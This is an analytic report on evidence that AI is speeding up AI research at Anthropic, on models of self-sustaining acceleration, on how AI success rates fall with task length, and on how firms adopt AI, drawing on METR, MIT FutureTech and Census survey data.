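METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

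Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that such details could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, especially for the share credited to AI.

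An earlier disclosure shows how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the research speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

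### One step or a continuing acceleration?

Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading of the public data but not of the full set, because the newer unreleased models score too high for it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI.)

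The newest models matter so much because a faster rate of progress and a one-time jump produce similar totals at first. As a rough calculation, suppose AECI had been rising by 15 points a year. It would rise by 28.5 points in a year at 1.9 times that rate, or by 20.8 at the old rate plus a Mythos-sized step of 5.8 points. Halfway through the year, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the two totals would differ by only about one point. By the end of the year, in October 2026, they would differ by almost eight.

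METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A step and a faster trend could also have occurred together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give Mythos time to affect research, gave a slope about 1.7 times the old one. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. This is hard to confirm with so few models and such large error bars. Some of the unreleased models may also be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, which would make them weaker evidence than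 the same number of independent models.

The cause is also somewhat uncertain. In response to METR's assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's twofold speed-up came in late 2025 and is visible in the public ECI. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. This would also explain why the industry's overall record did not accelerate a second time.

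The objection is fairly convincing for late 2025, and METR also thinks other factors mattered then. The reason the pace has kept up since is less clear. Late gains from reinforcement learning should either put Anthropic on a steeper straight line or fade, whereas a strengthening research loop should keep bending the line upwards. One year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

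### How much faster do researchers work?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the speed of researchers' work. Part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not accelerated, so methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, and squares it because labour is only one of the two inputs to research. Labour would then have to be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current figure at perhaps ten.

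That is close to what Anthropic's staff believe. In informal polls in October, where people voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people answer such questions poorly.

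Others doubt gains this large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview very unlikely, where "fourfold" means that AI helps as much as if every employee could think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

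Cotra's arithmetic can also be used to work out labour productivity from overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's estimate with all developers included, and better methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, then methods need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour needs to be about three times as productive. A modest difference between estimates of overall progress therefore implies a large difference between estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

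The interviews suggest that some of the gain is going into extra experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, as Brinsa points out, and ten quick experiments may yield nothing useful. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress.

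### Two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether the loop could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In the paper's model, capability means only the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research work AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks.

Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains can sustain an acceleration alone. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can do, but the project still has to wait for people to do the rest. In the strictest case, where research needs every task in fixed proportions, an AI that can do 90% of tasks can make research at most ten times as fast, however many copies are running. If only capability improves, the same amount of labour from the same chips has to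 be spread over more tasks.

Each condition is met if its rate of return is above 1, as in the simple loop. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates

returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research labour = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are logarithmic. They mean that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and the mix of short and long tasks in its test suite. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that previously only humans could do. Even excluding horizon growth from extra compute, the estimated return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

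Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so the acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

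Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Estimates of how much efficiency improves each year vary widely. The price of running open-weight models suggests that it more than triples. The part of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that does not depend on scale suggests a gain of only about 9%.

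### Experiments and research judgment

The most serious omission in Tadepalli's model, which the paper acknowledges, is compute for experiments. Developers' computing budgets grew along with their staff over the period the data cover, so extra experiments probably produced some of the measured gains. Returns would then be lower with a fixed supply of chips, and a fall of about 6% would bring the baseline for efficiency down to 1. If Cotra's square-root rule held, the threshold would be about 2, near the top of Tadepalli's 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

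This doesn't mean that Anthropic's acceleration is about to end. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data, although Anthropic redacted the details. Computing power is also still growing, so progress can speed up for a while even if the loop could not sustain itself with a fixed supply of chips. A fall in investment would slow that growth.

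Improving AI at the tasks it already does also has diminishing returns. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) shows, in a general model of research, that a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the research budget. If machines account for 40% of spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up research by about 4%. When tasks depend on one another, that share shrinks as machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, because more of the budget goes to the people doing the rest.

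Those remaining tasks may include deciding what to try next. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Models also did poorly when METR asked them to design useful evaluations.

Tadepalli's capability estimate could miss this weakness because it assumes that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. But the return would have to fall by about 70%, from 3.45 to 1, before capability growth became too slow. The model could also be too pessimistic, because it treats better research judgment than any human's only as greater efficiency at that task and so leaves out any acceleration driven by superhuman judgment.

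### A faster trend or a sudden jump?

The doubling that METR estimated was in the rate of progress, so Anthropic gained about one extra year of progress over twelve months rather than in a sudden jump.

A self-sustaining acceleration can be gradual. In the simple loop, with r at Tadepalli's baseline of 1.07 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the tenth doubling would take almost eight months. With r at 2.52, the second doubling would take about four months, and all later doublings together would take little more than two months. Even that acceleration would not be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, but people would have almost no time to react.

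Some forecasters expect progress closer to the fast case. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz writes that one could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both extrapolate from a short and uncertain trend. But recent forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, who tracked time horizons in 2025, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

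Secrecy could make publicly visible progress jump even if research inside the companies speeds up smoothly. If research ran at twice its old rate, a developer that released nothing for six months could release what used to be a year's worth of progress in one day. Public progress would also be jerkier than the research itself if developers held their models back for different lengths of time.

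## Does AI take over tasks gradually or all at once?

Even if AI models improve steadily, workers could experience the change as sudden. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT FutureTech, contrasts two ways AI could get better at tasks. In "crashing waves", AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, and then does the same with another group. In a "rising tide", success rates climb gradually across many tasks together. The paper found mostly a rising tide in written work. But employers may still hand over work abruptly, because they often can't replace only part of a process.

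### How workers graded the models

The study started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios based on these tasks. Splitting a restaurant bill three ways, with happy-hour discounts, a gift card and separate taxes on food and alcohol, is one that takes a person about five minutes. Another, designing a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer's junior staff, takes about a week.

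Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. An answer passed if it scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager could use it without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Overall, 60% of answers passed, about half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

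### How success falls with task length

Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve to the ratings:

chance of success = σ(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T)

T is the number of minutes the task takes a person, and σ is again an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. The expression in brackets is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds by 0.27. Starting from 60% success:

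ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405

0.405 − 0.27 = 0.135, or 53.4% success

So a task ten times as long lowers success by only about 6.6 percentage points.

Success falls much faster with task length on METR's software tasks. When the MIT researchers fitted the same equation to METR's data, the slope was −1.08, which means success would fall from 60% to 34% if tasks became ten times longer. The fall is even steeper for a single model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter to a sixth as long as those on which they succeed half the time. That implies a slope of about −2, or a fall from 60% to 17% for the same tenfold increase. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks over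 about four hours. The MIT curve falls only from 70% to 59% between those two lengths.

The slope determines how suddenly AI goes from failing at a task to succeeding. In the MIT data, the best models' success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success grew by about 50% a year, at nearly the same rate for short and long tasks. At that pace, a task would take almost 11 years to go from 10% success to 90%. In a crashing wave, with a slope of −2 and time horizons that double every 131 days, it would take a little over two and a half years, which would still give an attentive employer some warning.

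In the MIT results, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which looks faster than the progress METR measured. But success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases that length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

### Why the two curves differ

METR's focus on software doesn't seem to explain why its curve is steeper than MIT's. In the MIT data, the slope for computing and mathematical occupations was −0.29, close to the overall slope. METR's suite also includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the MIT curve, but the estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the gap.

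Mertens and colleagues think the type of task is probably more important. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have definite right answers, while theirs are often open-ended. The scoring also differs, because a program with one serious error fails METR's automatic test, but someone rating a 700-word plan for a leadership programme can't see whether the programme would work. If raters are more lenient when mistakes are hard to see, long tasks will look easier than they are.

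Random mistakes by raters would also flatten the curve, but they can't explain most of the difference. To shrink a 90-point fall to 11 points, raters would have to give the wrong verdict about 44% of the time, barely better than guessing. The slope was also the same for raters who passed every attention check as for those who failed one.

Screening the tasks may have made progress look smoother. The study used GPT-4 to filter out tasks it classified as unlikely to benefit much from language models. Those tasks are the most likely to go from impossible to easy later, and the study can't detect such jumps in tasks it excluded.

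### Good answers are not whole jobs

The scenarios gave the models all the information they needed, but real work often involves finding it first. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University. This person has to use several awkward computer systems, work out which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. None of this is intellectually extraordinary, but it would be hard to put into a prompt.

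MIT FutureTech's announcement of the study, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, acknowledged findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Such projects may require a model to handle files, clarify what a client wants and complete the work. A model can therefore complete most of an occupation's written tasks acceptably and still be unable to do the job. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates don't mean that the same share of tasks can or should be automated today.

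### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that models will pass 88% to 97% of tasks by 2030, depending on task length, if the odds of success keep rising at the same rate and the slope relating success to task length stays the same. For work at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) noted that an April version of the study projected 80% to 95% by 2029. The later estimates imply about the same range for that year.

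The researchers call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in chips and methods could all slow. That label seems too strong, because the newest models in the study came out in August 2025 and METR's assessment suggests that at least one leading developer has sped up since then.

Progress in percentage points also slows as success approaches 100%. At the study's pace, going from 70% to 90% takes about three years, and going from 90% to 99% takes almost six more. An employer that needs 99% success on tasks that take an hour and a half would therefore wait until about 2034, even if the 2030 projection is right.

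### How reliable is reliable enough?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to estimate how much task length shrinks when an employer demands more reliability. Like the earlier ten-step example, it assumes a constant chance of failure, here for each minute that the work would take a person. The longest task an AI can do with 99% success is then

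ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 1/70

of its 50% time horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, about the level of the best models in late 2026, that is roughly 35 minutes. If horizons double every 131 days, the model's successors would need a little over two years to do 40-hour tasks at 99%.

Ord's curve fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, but the two diverge at high reliability. A logistic curve with a slope of −2 would put the 99% horizon at about 12 minutes, compared with 35 on Ord's curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks could distort them.

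An average success rate can also understate what an employer could automate. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, points out that a two-thirds success rate could mean that AI handles some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it succeeds at each task only some of the time. METR found a mixture of the two on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If an employer could tell which tasks were in the reliable third, it could automate those without waiting for the average to rise. But METR runs each task only about six times, so a perfect record does not prove that a model is 99% reliable. A model with a 90% success rate would pass six times in a row more than half the time.

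*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. Accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models still often got different results when they repeated a task, and some did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

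This doesn't mean that failure rates hardly improved, because the researchers designed their consistency score to measure reliability separately from accuracy. A model that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, while one that improves from never succeeding to succeeding half the time gets the worst possible score. That inconsistency is still a problem for employers. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

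### Why a smooth rise can lead to an abrupt switch

Suppose a firm pays $20 for a person to process a claim. An AI model costs $1 per claim and a person can check its work for $6. If the check finds a failure, someone has to redo the claim for $20. If nobody checks, each failure costs the firm $500. These are the costs per claim at different success rates, assuming that people make no mistakes:

| AI success rate | Person alone | AI with checks | AI without checks |
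|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $20 | $21 | $351 |
| 60% | $20 | $15 | $201 |
| 90% | $20 | $9 | $51 |
| 98% | $20 | $7.40 | $11 |
| 99% | $20 | $7.20 | $6 |

The firm should start using AI with checks when the AI's success rate passes 35%, and drop the checks when it passes 98.75%. Dropping the checks cuts human work from almost a third of the original amount to none, apart from dealing with the rare failures. A tiny improvement in the model can therefore eliminate a team of checkers, while at first saving the firm almost no money per claim.

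A firm may also hand over several steps at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model AI working through consecutive steps while a person checks only the last one. In one of their examples, three steps would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it should give AI only the third, and the process takes 35.4 units of human time. But checking the last step takes only 4 units per attempt, and AI gets all three steps right about a quarter of the time, so the firm can have AI do all three and retry until it succeeds. This takes 15.6 units of human time on average.

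AI therefore takes over the middle step even though it fails there 70% of the time. If the other numbers stay the same, AI's improvement at the middle step saves no human time until its success rate there reaches about 12%. At that point the firm should give AI the first two steps together, and by the time the rate reaches 30%, total human time has fallen by more than half.

The example assumes that attempts are independent, so retrying eventually works. But GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks every time, and retrying won't help with tasks like those. Still, Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI performs in real workflows tend to be next to each other, as their model predicts.

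The uneven abilities that Toner describes can delay a firm's switch to AI and then make it more abrupt. If AI can do nine steps of a process but the tenth depends on information nobody has written down, the firm may keep its old process for years. Once someone solves that problem, the firm can change all ten steps at once.

### Many employers with different thresholds

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) shows that, when costs are linear and nothing else limits the choice, a firm should switch all of a worker's tasks to AI as soon as AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower. How sudden this looks across the economy depends on how much the switching point varies between firms.

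Suppose the success rates that firms require are spread evenly (in log-odds) from 90% to 99.9%. At the pace in the MIT study, models would take more than 11 years to satisfy every firm. If every firm instead required between 98.5% and 99%, models would satisfy them all within about a year of each other, even with no change in the pace of AI progress.

Fixed costs are one reason for the variation. Before language models, firms often had to build a separate system for each task. Thompson gives the example of a camera system that spots spoiled ingredients, which might be worth buying for a factory that bakes 70 million loaves a year but not for a corner bakery. In his group's earlier study of about 1,000 visual tasks, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all of them. A general-purpose language model is much cheaper to start using, so large and small firms may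 now reach their switching points closer together. But firms still have to pay to have the model's work checked, and a mistake can do far more harm in a hospital than in a marketing agency.

Firms also can't all reorganise at once. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models firms that can each reorganise only at random intervals. In this model, a better AI system can start a shift towards automation that continues after AI stops improving, as more firms get their chance to reorganise. A price cut by a major AI provider could make automation worthwhile for thousands of firms on the same day, but their workers might feel the effects over several years.

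## How uneven is AI adoption, and why?

By October 2026 about a quarter of American businesses were using AI. Among firms with 250 or more employees the share was about 41%, and the gaps between industries were even wider. But even in firms that use AI, people usually work with it for only a small part of the week. Adoption can therefore look fast or slow depending on whether it is measured by the number of firms using AI or the amount of work they do with it.

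### Adoption by firm size and industry

The most representative figures on firms come from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. One question is whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the results of six surveys, ending with the one for the two weeks to 4 October 2026:

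| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms adopt AI at a slightly higher rate than firms just above them in size. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that young firms tend to use AI actively, and young firms are often small.

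Large firms are also more likely to count as users in the survey because a firm qualifies if any part of it used AI. If each employee had a 1% chance of using AI for work in a given fortnight, 4% of four-person firms would qualify, compared with 92% of firms with 250 people. The gap in the survey is far smaller than that, perhaps because the person who fills in the form ignores occasional use or doesn't know about it. So the table doesn't show that a typical employee of a large firm uses AI more.

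Industry makes a bigger difference than size. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May, AI was used by 39.7% of businesses in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. The effects of industry and size add up. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found the highest rates in information, professional services and finance, where 50% to 60% of very large firms used AI.

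Payment records show a similar pattern but higher adoption. Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of Ramp's customers met this definition in September 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also finds that industry matters much more than firm size in Ramp's data, and that information and finance again have the highest adoption rates.

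Health care ranks behind manufacturing and retail for AI adoption in Ramp's data but above the national average in the Census survey. Ramp's data miss free tools and AI features inside other software, which may be how many clinics use AI, and Ramp's customers may not be typical. Sector averages can also hide large gaps. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

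The national figure has risen fairly smoothly, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's table of the Census results. Growth sped up over that period, from 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks to 4.8 points in the next 24.

### The false alarm of 2025

A year earlier, the same survey had seemed to show adoption falling. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a widely shared chart titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. It used a six-survey average, like the table above. Among firms with 250 or more employees, AI use fell from a peak of around 14% in July to about 12% in August.

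This was weak evidence of a decline. By Allen's count, the survey was getting about 20,000 responses at the end of 2025, and 2.2% of them, or roughly 440, came from firms that large. With 440 responses and a true rate of 13%, sampling error alone would move a single survey's result by up to 3 points in either direction, and the average of six surveys by about 1.3 points. Measuring the fall from the highest point on the chart also makes it look bigger.

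Growth in AI adoption probably did slow that spring. Allen looked at five large industries and found that growth eased in most of them around the second quarter of 2025, though not in finance. But the national adoption rate still grew by 68% in the year to September, from under 6% of firms to nearly 10%. There is therefore some support for reading Apollo's chart as a sign that adoption was growing more slowly, but it would be wrong to conclude that big companies were giving up on AI.

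Willison's updated chart shows the share of large firms using AI rising from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The chart can't show how Apollo's line would have continued, because the Census Bureau changed the question in between. Still, a ten-point rise in eight months is hard to reconcile with a lasting decline.

### A question that changed twice

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The new question covered AI in any business function, and the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% in September to 17.3% in November.

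Joining the two series produces a jump of about seven points in two months, equal to almost two years of progress at the previous rate of 3.9 points a year. The jump is almost entirely an artefact, and the size of the artefact varied by industry. Allen reports that measured adoption rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm can easily use AI in the office but not on the production line.

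Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) criticized the old question, arguing that the official figures had been implausibly low for years. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* used European data to estimate that 34% of American firms would report using AI if the question covered any purpose. The reworded question produced about half that figure, so the wording explains a good part of the low figures but perhaps not all of it.

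On 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the wording again, this time because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The national rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. In health care, reported use fell from 27.6% to 24.6% in the first survey with the new wording. This may not mean that adoption declined again, because the sector also dropped three points in February, when the question hadn't changed, and recovered two weeks later.

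### Why the surveys range from 18% to 78%

Allen compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census data, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) for their jobs. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

Measured AI adoption depends partly on whether surveys count firms or the workers they employ. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% by number of firms and 56% by number of workers.

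Later Census figures suggest that differences of this kind explain only part of the gap, though Allen thinks they are probably the main explanation. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting firms by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%. That increase accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the lowest estimate and the highest. The rest must come from factors such as who answers and how they interpret the question. Executives may feel some pressure to say their company uses AI. Census respondents may assume, after years of the narrower question, that only substantial use counts. About one in ten say they don't know.

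For the question of smooth or jerky progress, it is safer to follow one survey with one wording than to compare levels across surveys.

### Having AI and using it

AI has changed firms much less than adoption rates might suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity.

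The Census Bureau got similar answers about jobs. Of the firms it asked between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change in employment from AI, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases (as recounted in Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common use, while production and distribution were among the least common.

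Executives' own use of AI is a poor guide to their staff's, so surveys of workers are more useful here. In May 2026, 45.2% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only for 6.3% of all working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). These figures imply that the average user spends about 14% of the working week using AI, or five and a half hours, assuming that users work average hours. The same survey put the time saved at 2.2% of all working hours, or about 20 minutes for each hour of use.

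Daily use at work is growing from a low base. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 9% of workers used generative AI every workday. A year later, the share in the same survey series was 12%. The polling company Gallup reported 8% in mid-2025. In February 2026, its figure was 13%, and half of all workers used AI at least occasionally, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

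Use outside work is more common and may be growing in bursts. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about 24% of American adults used chatbots daily in February 2026. The polling firm SSRS (2026) found that the share who used them weekly rose from 52% to 65% between February and May. But 51% of adults in Pew's survey said in February that they didn't use chatbots at all, so at least one of the two surveys must be off. The 13-point rise in three months is also somewhat doubtful, since use at work rose by only 4.5 points in the six months to May. However, Epoch AI's polling also found rapid growth, with near-daily AI use more than doubling, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October.

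How deeply firms use AI seems to have changed less. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that businesses used about the same number of AI technologies on average in June 2026 as in September 2023. Only 15% of firms with ten or more employees said more than half of their staff used AI in their daily work.

The Yotzov survey is somewhat out of date on how many people use AI, but its broader finding, that many firms have AI and few have reorganised around it, still held up reasonably well in mid-2026.

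### S-curves of adoption

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. Imitation is one reason. In a classic study of two Iowa farming communities, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross (1943) found that all but two of 259 farmers took up hybrid seed corn between 1928 and 1941. Salesmen persuaded many of the early ones, and the later ones mostly followed their neighbours. A simple model of this kind is

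yearly gain = q × share using × share not using

where q measures how readily people copy one another. If q is 0.5, a technology that 5% of firms use gains about 2.4 percentage points a year. At 25% it gains 9.4 points, and at 50% it gains 12.5, after which growth slows. Adoption can therefore accelerate even if the product stays exactly the same and no firm becomes any keener on it, because there are more users to copy.

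A q of 0.5 happens to match the Census data from November 2025 to October 2026. If adoption follows that curve, half of American firms will use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by the middle of 2033. This projection assumes that every firm will eventually want AI. If only half ever do, the same data imply that adoption is now growing at close to its fastest rate and will soon slow.

| Date | If all firms eventually adopt | If half eventually adopt |
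|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 25% | 25% |
| October 2027 | 35% | 33% |
| October 2029 | 59% | 44% |

The two curves differ by only about two points after a year, so an investor or a minister would have to wait a long time to tell which one adoption was following. The recent pick-up in growth fits the first curve a little better. So does an exploratory analysis in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, where Poleg found that growth under the old survey wording rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. But better models or a few noisy surveys could have produced the same pattern.

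Besides imitation, adoption can follow an S-curve because firms need different levels of reliability before they switch. Uneven model abilities make those differences larger, because AI becomes useful for some kinds of work years before others. The most popular uses are the ones that models have been good at the longest. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% report using it for writing or editing. But when Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared actual use with scores for how suitable each occupation and task is for AI, the scores explained some of the variation in adoption, but far from all of it.

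### What factories did with electricity

Firms may also adopt a technology long before they benefit much from it, because they have to reorganise first. The usual example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took another two decades to reach half.

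In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, and a broken shaft could stop the whole floor. The first factories to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

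The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still made money. Cheap power from regional utilities also didn't arrive until the 1910s.

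Electric motors spread fairly smoothly over forty years, but most of their effect on productivity came in a single decade. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in 1919–29 than in the decade before, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of the motors.

David was writing about computers, which in 1990 had also spread widely without much visible effect on productivity. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is doing roughly what the early factory owners did with their large motors. But it can reorganise without waiting for an old building to wear out.

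### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this lag more precisely in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a general-purpose technology (one that much of the economy can use, such as electricity or computing), firms have to retrain people, redesign processes and invent new products. These are investments, but national statistics mostly don't record them as such. Measured productivity therefore dips or stagnates at first and then rises, so its graph is shaped like a J.

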